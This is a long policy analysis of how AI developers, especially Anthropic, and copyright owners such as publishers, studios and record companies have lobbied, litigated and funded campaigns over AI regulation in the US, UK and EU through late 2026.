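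Another, simpler question is whether the company itself would have to give anything up. Diamond had to stop using white phosphorus, and DuPont had to stop making CFCs. Philip Morris accepted limits on its advertising but kept its best-selling product. The dairy industry gave up nothing, because the tax fell only on its competitors.

None of the three companies that faced a real hazard was the first to ask for rules. Academics exposed the disease among match workers, scientists discovered the ozone damage, and the FDA tried to regulate tobacco while Philip Morris was still suing to stop it. Each company came to support rules after it had reason to expect that government or the courts would act against it anyway. Their support probably made the laws easier to pass, but others had already done the hardest work.

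## AI developers that ask for regulation

Some AI developers asked for regulation much earlier than DuPont and Philip Morris, which supported rules on their own industries only after years of resistance. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI opposed a California bill to regulate them, and developers have been divided ever since. Anthropic has backed several state safety laws and paid for political campaigns in favour of regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta have mostly wanted a single, lighter federal standard.

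### The developers' record on each bill

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed it | Both opposed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (failed 2025) | Opposed it | Had asked for federal law to override state AI laws | Both reportedly lobbied for it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked for a way to comply through federal or European commitments | Meta called it a positive step |
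| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | An industry group that includes Meta called it unworkable |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) | Circulated a draft of its own | Not among the sponsor's published endorsers | Not among the sponsor's published endorsers |

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. OpenAI argued in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set such rules. Meta objected that it would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported the bill but said the decision was tough.

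Anthropic's first letter, in July 2024, offered to support the bill if lawmakers removed penalties for developers that had not yet caused harm and dropped a planned regulator. Lawmakers accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller account in a December 2026 social media post. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Amodei had expected a veto unless at least one large developer stayed neutral. He sketched several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and called Newsom. Anthropic weakened the bill's enforcement, but the other large developers wanted no bill at all.

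SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047, the bill it replaced. Developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need an outside audit. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

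Anthropic's view of New York's RAISE Act changed as lawmakers reworked it. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, New York had cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the signed version and also asked for a federal law.

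Amodei says Anthropic has since pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the Illinois law. The Massachusetts Senate considered making large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risk every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies over the proposal. This disagreement is better evidence of a real split than SB 53, because frequent outside evaluation would require more than the developers already did.

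### Anthropic's own federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft was much less strict than what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had asked for in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

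Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the leaked draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or common standard. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm from leaving the model in use.

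The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. The critics included Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose campaign for Congress had received support from a political group that Anthropic helps to fund. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

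Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft bill put the company's published framework into legal language at the request of federal policymakers and did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz objected that a draft circulated as late as September would serve as a template, so its weak terms mattered even if Anthropic wanted more. Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

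Amodei went further in December, saying that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that the clause overriding state laws was too broad. He said he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. This plausibly explains why the document was careless, but congressional staff could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had not read it, and they might have copied it.

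### The call for mandatory checks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a new set of demands. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they first use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test and audit the models.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
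4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human guidance.
5. The law blocks the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The second and fifth principles contradict the leaked draft, which let evaluators certify themselves and made blocking difficult. Amodei also changed position on state laws. In the essay, as quoted in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), he wants any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he then promised to lobby personally for such rules in the states and in Washington.

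Anthropic slowed its own work at the same time. It put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights from theft. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better ones. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead.

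Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards, and limits on AI systems' intelligence that would change over time. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) said Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

### The super PACs

The developers' disagreement also reached the 2026 elections. Two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for each party, spent most of the AI money in congressional races:

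| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz, with $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, through a linked nonprofit; Amodei, with $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in favour |

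Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic has given at least $20 million to the nonprofit linked to Public First. The company barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for other work can free a group's remaining money for campaigns.

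The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First supported Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future opposed him. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, but Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

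The networks spent less in the general election. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, and most of the Republicans that either network supported lost. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

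Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But others in the industry did not accept that they had lost, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, on which the AI groups modelled themselves, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White points out that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI super PACs had a similar record, and most of the money they spent on competitive races supported losing candidates.

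Public First interprets the results too favourably to itself, since many of its own candidates also lost. Voters were also angry about data centres and rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same day, which is weak evidence of their views on safety audits. Still, the results gave legislators less reason to fear that a super PAC like Leading the Future could end their careers.

### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

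Opponents of regulation often accuse Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported that after Amodei's December post, social media users asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and some said he wanted to suppress open-weight models that threatened Anthropic's business.

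In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular channels. By this definition, a rule can help the company that asked for it without being capture. Capture can also mean rules that are too weak, or no rules at all.

In early 2024, researchers interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared weak rules, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. In 15 of the interviews, specialists named agenda-setting, such as persuading lawmakers which dangers matter, as an important channel of influence. One said that developers were not trying to build barriers because they had yet to turn their products into a business. That reason no longer holds,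 since Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Another said that barriers to entry made little sense as a motive when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument.

The bills mostly exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covered "only the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, as quoted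 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's second tier is the most likely place for an unfair burden, because it starts at only $50 million in revenue. With invented compliance costs, two developers that just cross the thresholds would compare like this:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
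| Yearly revenue | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
| Assumed yearly cost of compliance | $10 million | $50 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 1% |
| Cost as a share of AI spending | 3% | 1.5% |

The smaller company pays 20 times as much relative to its revenue, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. But it already spends nearly seven times its revenue on AI and must be relying on investors' money, so another 3% is unlikely to stop it. A start-up with revenue below $50 million would be exempt from the audit, even if it had spent $3 billion on AI. This helps new competitors, but it also weakens the bill, since a model can be dangerous before its developer has many customers.

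Amodei's proposals would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its competitors. Constantin notes that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so a limit on recursive self-improvement could apply to it immediately. The limit's effect on competition depends on what triggers it. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait before being used in research. If a leading company trained four such models in a year, it would lose up to eight weeks of their use, while a company just behind it would lose nothing and could catch up. If the trigger were a fixed level of ability, every company that reached it would have to wait, and the leader would be more likely to keep its lead.

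The complaint about open-weight models is stronger. Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a release as well as block one. OpenAI could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a company that had published a model's weights could not take them back. An open-weight developer would therefore have to satisfy the government before release, and might decide not to publish at all. Companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic, would benefit. There is also a sound safety reason to treat open-weight models differently, because no one can withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

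Competition from China weakens the theory that Anthropic seeks regulation for profit. American law cannot easily make a developer in China wait 14 days or accept evaluators in its offices, so Anthropic could lose customers to Chinese developers under American rules. To be sure of profiting, Anthropic would also need limits on Chinese models.

### Is support cheap?

Safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that developers support only rules that are too weak to matter. SB 53 fits this description fairly well. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised on the stock market. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees predicted this pattern, in which a large company turns its existing practices into law and makes its competitors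 match them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI prompted Amodei's December post with a version of this criticism. As 华尔街见闻 reports it, Bullock said that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but that people should now judge the company by its actions. The leaked draft is the best evidence for Bullock's view. Anthropic had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block models, but the text it privately offered Congress would make blocking harder. Wei and colleagues had noted that many companies in the industry support regulation much less in private than in public. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the draft had put Anthropic on the defensive, despite its reputation for promoting safety.

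In the June essay, Amodei replies that stricter laws would have been premature in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Transparency rules, he argues, would produce the evidence needed to write better laws later. In December Amodei added that the company had sought the strictest rules that could pass, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had attacked it for doing so.

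Anthropic's claim that political conditions limited its demands is reasonable for 2025, when even a modest federal standard had no prospect of passing and Congress was considering a ban on state laws. It is less convincing for the October draft, which came after a summer of serious AI incidents. Political conditions cannot explain why that draft was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House.

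Anthropic's voluntary delay is more persuasive than any of its statements because the delay gave competitors time to catch up. But Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, and it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had plenty of cash. Support for a binding rule that Anthropic could not end would be stronger evidence.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The largest technology companies could afford to comply with any of these rules. If compliance cost Microsoft $50 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for why Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta reportedly all lobbied in 2025 for the ten-year ban on state AI laws. These companies sell AI to businesses in every state, so rules for deployers would affect them and their customers, and a power to halt a model could interrupt services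 those customers depend on.

Microsoft was once closer to Altman's position. In May 2023 it proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. A company with its own licensed data centres might have gained from such a rule, and people who worried about entrenchment in 2023 often had this kind of licensing in mind. The current bills do not create a licensing system for developers. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in frontier developers, which gives them a reason to oppose rules that would reduce the value of those investments.

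Meta has worked against regulation more openly. It refused to sign the European code of practice and set up its own super PACs for state elections, to which it had reportedly committed about $65 million by February 2026. The $79 million that Stan reports excludes this money because it covers only congressional seats. Meta used to publish the weights of its most capable models, which gave it a particular reason to fear rules that hold developers responsible for what others do with their models.

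Wei and colleagues found that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that larger companies may have more control over the associations' positions. Lawmakers can mistake an association's position for the view of the whole industry. When Anthropic publicly disagrees with other developers, it shows lawmakers that the industry is divided, and this may influence them more than its lobbying spending does.

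### Developers and the five questions

An AI accident can cost a careful developer money even if a competitor caused it, a risk that nuclear operators also feared in their industry after Three Mile Island. But developers also gain from moving fast, and one that slows down alone may lose customers. Anthropic can choose its own safety measures, but it needs a law to impose them on OpenAI, Google and Meta. It has no easy alternative to lobbying, unlike an insurer, which can exclude AI risks from its policies.

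The industry is also concentrated enough to lobby. Anthropic has a large share of a small market, so it passes Olson's test more easily than almost any bank or hospital. It has paid for much of the campaign alone, and safety advocates with no commercial interest benefit from the money.

The regulation Anthropic asked for in November would amount to full oversight of frontier AI, and no other business interest has asked for as much. But Anthropic is a less independent advocate than a car insurer, which gains whenever cars become safer, however strict the rule. Anthropic stops gaining from a rule once it restricts Anthropic more than its competitors. Its support is most reliable for outside testing, which it says it wants for everyone, and least reliable for emergency powers, which could let an official shut down its main product.

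Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), and Trahan has already proposed a version of the FRONTIER Act that lets states go further. Amodei has promised to support bills that follow his principles or to seek changes to them. In 2024, Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 removed some of the state's power to act before harm occurred. If its lobbyists now ask Congress to move the decision to halt a model from the Commerce Secretary to a court, as the leaked draft did, Anthropic will again be weakening enforcement of a bill it says it supports.

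## Publishers, studios and record companies

AI developers train their models on books, news articles, songs and films, usually without asking the owners. The models can then produce articles and songs that compete with the originals, so a publisher can end up supplying its competitors for free. Publishers, film studios and record companies want AI developers to ask for consent, pay for what they use and disclose it. They need disclosure because owners often cannot prove that a developer copied their work without seeing the training data.

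Copyright owners have put much of their effort into lawsuits, because the copying may already be illegal and they may not need a new law to make developers pay.

### The lawsuits

In the United States these cases depend on fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. Judges consider, among other things, how much the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the original's market. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. Publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

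The first rulings on books came in June 2025. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence. But he suggested that other authors could win with evidence that AI-written books would flood the market for theirs, an argument lawyers call market dilution.

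A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over the pirated library. The settlement amounts to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, four times the legal minimum of $750 per work, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by the time of the approval, Fortune (2026) reported. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

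The settlement covers only what Anthropic did before late August 2025. Authors can still sue over later copying and over its models' output. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but keeps its models, and it told the court that none of its commercial models had trained on those files. The settlement cost less than 2% of the $81 billion Anthropic later raised on the stock market.

The largest open case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times. The two sides finished their written arguments on fair use in late November 2026, and Judge Sidney Stein will schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein accepted 56 outside briefs. Record companies, newspaper groups, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds backed the plaintiffs. CCIA, TechNet and the consumer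 group Public Knowledge backed OpenAI and Microsoft.

The Justice Department filed a statement on fair use in September, which OpenAI cites in its favour. The Times and other news publishers asked Judge Stein to give the statement no weight, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026).

The possible awards are enormous. Publishers in the case say OpenAI used 10.8 million of their works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If they proved infringement of every one and received only the minimum, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe $8.1 billion:

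10.8 million × $750 = $8.1 billion.

Publishers, studios and record companies are unlikely to prove everything they claim in court, but even a small chance of winning billions justifies a large legal budget. Lobbying for a safety rule offers them no similar payoff.

Other cases continue. Judge Chhabria has set the first trial over Meta's use of pirated books for 3 May 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*, 2026). *Three publishers challenge Google over AI copyright infringement* (Washenko, 2026) reported a new dispute in July, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

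### What happens after a developer pays

Many copyright owners have sold licences to AI companies, often while suing others. Some of the sums below come from press reports, because the companies rarely publish them:

| Owner | Licence | What it did about other developers |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, May 2024, reportedly more than $250 million over five years | Two of its companies sued the AI search firm Perplexity in October 2024 |
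| The Atlantic, Vox Media and Condé Nast | OpenAI, 2024 | Sued the AI developer Cohere in February 2025 |
| The New York Times | Amazon, May 2025, reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year | Kept suing OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Universal Music | Udio, an AI music generator, October 2025 | Kept suing Udio's competitor Suno |

A licence therefore changes the target of an owner's lobbying but does not end it, because the owner now has a licence to renew. If Congress or the courts let AI companies train on any work without paying, OpenAI would have less reason to renew News Corp's licence. A campaign that raised the chance of renewal on the same terms by 2 percentage points would be worth $5 million to News Corp alone. According to Public Citizen's count, News Corp still employed lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, though not necessarily on copyright.

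The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, also kept lobbying after Universal's deal with Udio. In April 2026 it praised a draft law that would ban unlicensed training. The Authors Guild also endorsed the draft, while its members were waiting for payments from Anthropic.

There are also signs that deals with AI companies can soften these industries' opposition to them. Universal and Udio went from a lawsuit to planning a music service together. Disney agreed in December 2025 to license characters to OpenAI's video generator and buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares, although the plan collapsed after OpenAI closed the video app in 2026. A studio that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if an official suspended one of the company's models. Even an ordinary licence gives a publisher some interest in its customer's growth. Payment is unlikely to stop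 these industries from lobbying on copyright, but it gives them another reason to stay out of arguments over dangerous models.

### Tennessee's musicians and the moratorium

Copyright does not protect the sound of a person's voice. In 2024, after AI imitations of famous singers spread online, Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, the first state law to protect people from AI copies of their voices. It lets performers sue over unauthorised copies and sue companies that distribute software made mainly to produce such copies, so the law regulates some developers as well as users.

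The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025, threatened the ELVIS Act. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, opposed the moratorium in a letter to Senate leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The 33 groups that signed it argued that Congress normally sets a minimum of federal protection before it overrides the states, and that this bill had none. They also wanted to save state laws that require developers to disclose their training material. Most signers were unions, independent record companies and musicians' associations. Neither RIAA nor the film studios' Motion Picture Association (MPA) signed, although RIAA welcomed the moratorium's defeat.

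Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican with close ties to Nashville's music business, was the decisive senator. On 30 June she announced a compromise with Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child abuse material and the use of a person's likeness, according to Fox News. But the exemption did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. As EPIC pointed out, a law written to protect people from AI will usually burden it, so the ban might still have blocked the ELVIS Act.

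Child safety groups attacked the compromise, and so did a coalition of more than 130 organisations. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for AI safety, were among the four groups leading the coalition, and several musicians' organisations signed its letter. Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in removing the ban altogether. Cruz complained that "outside interests" had opposed an agreement that protected artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*.

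The music industry deserves part of the credit for the defeat of the AI moratorium, because it gave a Republican senator a local reason to resist her own party. But TIME (2025) attributes her change of mind particularly to child safety groups. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also credits governors, state attorneys general, unions and churches. Another factor was doubt about whether states would lose broadband money.

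The episode also shows how easily the industry might have dropped out of the fight. If the moratorium had fully exempted likeness laws, Nashville would have had much less reason to oppose it, even though it would still have blocked state safety laws. Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reports that Blackburn had already said a moratorium would have to wait until Congress passed its own protection, which implied that she could accept one afterwards.

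### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, the federal version of the ELVIS Act, would give every American a property right in their voice and visual likeness and require online platforms to remove unauthorised copies. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act* lists RIAA, MPA, SAG-AFTRA, Universal, Warner Music and YouTube among the bill's supporters. YouTube belongs to Google, and RIAA says American AI developers also championed the bill. Developers can support it without much sacrifice, because it doesn't require them to change how they train or test their models.

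The bill has wide support but has not passed. SAG-AFTRA gathered 16,000 signatures for it (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*), and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add another layer of internet censorship.

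On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES without a formal vote, which any senator can prevent. Cruz objected on free speech grounds, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The day before, he had blocked an AI safety bill in the same way. Like the FRONTIER Act, NO FAKES will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

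### Copyright and safety in one bill

In March 2026 Blackburn published a draft of a much broader law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It included NO FAKES and declared that unlicensed training on copyrighted works is not fair use. It would also have set up data collection on serious AI incidents, such as loss of control, and strengthened federal testing of advanced models. In return, it would have overridden at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

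Copyright owners and safety advocates both supported the draft. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) lists RIAA, MPA, the News/Media Alliance and the Authors Guild as supporters alongside Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. In their statements of support, RIAA and the music publishers wrote about unlicensed training, while Encode AI wrote about national security. None of the copyright owners quoted there mentioned testing models for catastrophic risk.

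RIAA also changed its tone on state powers. In July 2025 it said federal and state governments "both have a critical role to play" in protecting creators, and in April 2026 it thanked Blackburn for "a national rulebook". The two positions are consistent, since RIAA wants protection for creators and can get it from either level of government. But safety advocates who want states to stay free to pass stricter laws cannot rely on RIAA's help once a federal bill gives record companies what they need.

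The copyright clause probably made the draft harder to pass. The White House's own framework, published the same week, said that training on copyrighted works is legal and that Congress should leave the question to the courts. The Copyright Alliance, whose members include music companies, welcomed both documents. Complete Music Update's *Copyright Alliance welcomes separate AI documents published by White House and Congress* (2026) suggests this is because members sensibly would rather trust the courts than risk a law written by an administration that disagrees with them. Safety advocates can't rely on the courts in the same way, because no pending lawsuit would give them outside audits.

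A copyright clause could also divide the groups that support AI safety rules. Public Knowledge praised the FRONTIER Act, which does not deal with copyright, but sided with OpenAI on fair use. It would probably hesitate to support a bill that combined the FRONTIER Act's audits with Blackburn's ban on unlicensed training. Blackburn's own draft is weaker evidence of this division, because it also targeted social media companies and state laws, which gave opponents other reasons to resist it.

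### Britain and Europe

In 2025, British copyright owners tried to add a disclosure rule to an unrelated bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed the amendment, which would have made AI developers reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. Newspapers ran a joint front-page campaign against that plan, and Paul McCartney, Elton John and hundreds of others signed a letter.

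The Lords backed versions of the amendment several times, including by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May. The elected House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected them each time, once on the ground that the amendment would cost public money. The Lords gave way in June, and the bill became law without the amendment. It only required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI within nine months. The government has since dropped the opt-out as its preferred plan, so the campaign still stopped the change it feared most.

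The European Union put copyright and safety in the same law but kept them apart. Its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The code of practice has a separate copyright chapter, whose signatories promise to:

- respect machine-readable instructions not to copy a website
- leave paywalls intact and avoid known piracy sites
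- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works
- accept complaints from copyright owners.

A coalition of copyright owners said that the code and the related rules failed to protect them. The developer xAI thought the copyright chapter went too far and signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk. This is the clearest evidence that copyright demands can reduce support for a safety measure. Europe kept xAI's support for the safety chapter because developers could sign one chapter without the others. If xAI had had to accept the whole code or none of it, it might have refused, as Meta did.

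### Companies, unions and creators

Copyright owners and the people who create the works want different things. A studio can gain from AI by licensing old films to developers or by needing fewer workers. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike against the studios in 2023 partly over AI. Authors and publishers also have to divide any money they get from AI developers. Under the revised Anthropic copyright settlement, they split the payment for trade and university press books equally, according to Publishers Weekly (2025).

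Unions have supported frontier AI oversight more directly than companies have. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA asked Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, and more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers, including Jane Fonda and J.J. Abrams, signed a separate letter supporting it. The bill offered them no payment and no control over their work. Newsom vetoed it, but in the same month he signed two laws that SAG-AFTRA wanted on digital copies of performers, so the union's support for SB 1047 did not harm its own cause.

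Unions also fought the 2025 moratorium for broader reasons. SAG-AFTRA and the stage workers' union signed a labour movement letter against it, which the AFL-CIO (2025) published. The journalists' union, NewsGuild-CWA (2025), wrote in its own letter that it had negotiated more than three dozen contracts that cover AI at work. Union members live in many congressional districts, which matters to legislators, and famous performers attract attention that a trade association would have to buy. But signing a letter takes an actor little effort, and SAG-AFTRA's sustained campaigning has been for NO FAKES.

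### How far their demands overlap with AI oversight

| What they ask for | Would it help frontier AI oversight? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | Partly. An inspector could check whether a developer had left out dangerous biological research, but copyright owners want to find their own works |
| Freedom for states to pass AI laws | Yes, if they defend safety laws as well as their own |
| Consent and payment for training | Very little, because safe and dangerous models would cost more alike |
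| Control over voices and likenesses | No, because these laws concern impersonation and not catastrophic harm |

The TRAIN Act, which Blackburn included in her draft, would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer to find out which of the owner's works it had used, but a safety inspector could not use that power. California's law on training data is more useful for safety because it makes developers publish a general description of their data sets.

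Copyright law allows remedies beyond fines. In its 2023 complaint, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that contained its articles. Such an order would be more drastic than the temporary suspensions in the FRONTIER Act, but it would depend on a model's training data, not its danger. Having to pay for training data could also reduce competition, because a wealthy developer can afford a bill like Anthropic's, but a new company or an open-weight developer may not be able to.

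Publishers, studios and record companies lose from AI whether or not it is safe. A model that passed every safety audit could still write cheap novels that compete with publishers' books. Copyright owners can also sue developers or sell them licences instead of lobbying for safety rules.

Publishers, studios and record companies have had little trouble organising. Universal, Sony and Warner dominate recorded music, and a few studios dominate film, so Olson's theory predicts that they will lobby. Authors are a large, scattered group, which he expected to fail to organise. In the class action against Anthropic, no author had to contribute because the lawyers paid the costs in advance and took about 6.8% of the settlement. Class actions work only when there is a large sum to win, and a rule on model testing does not produce one.

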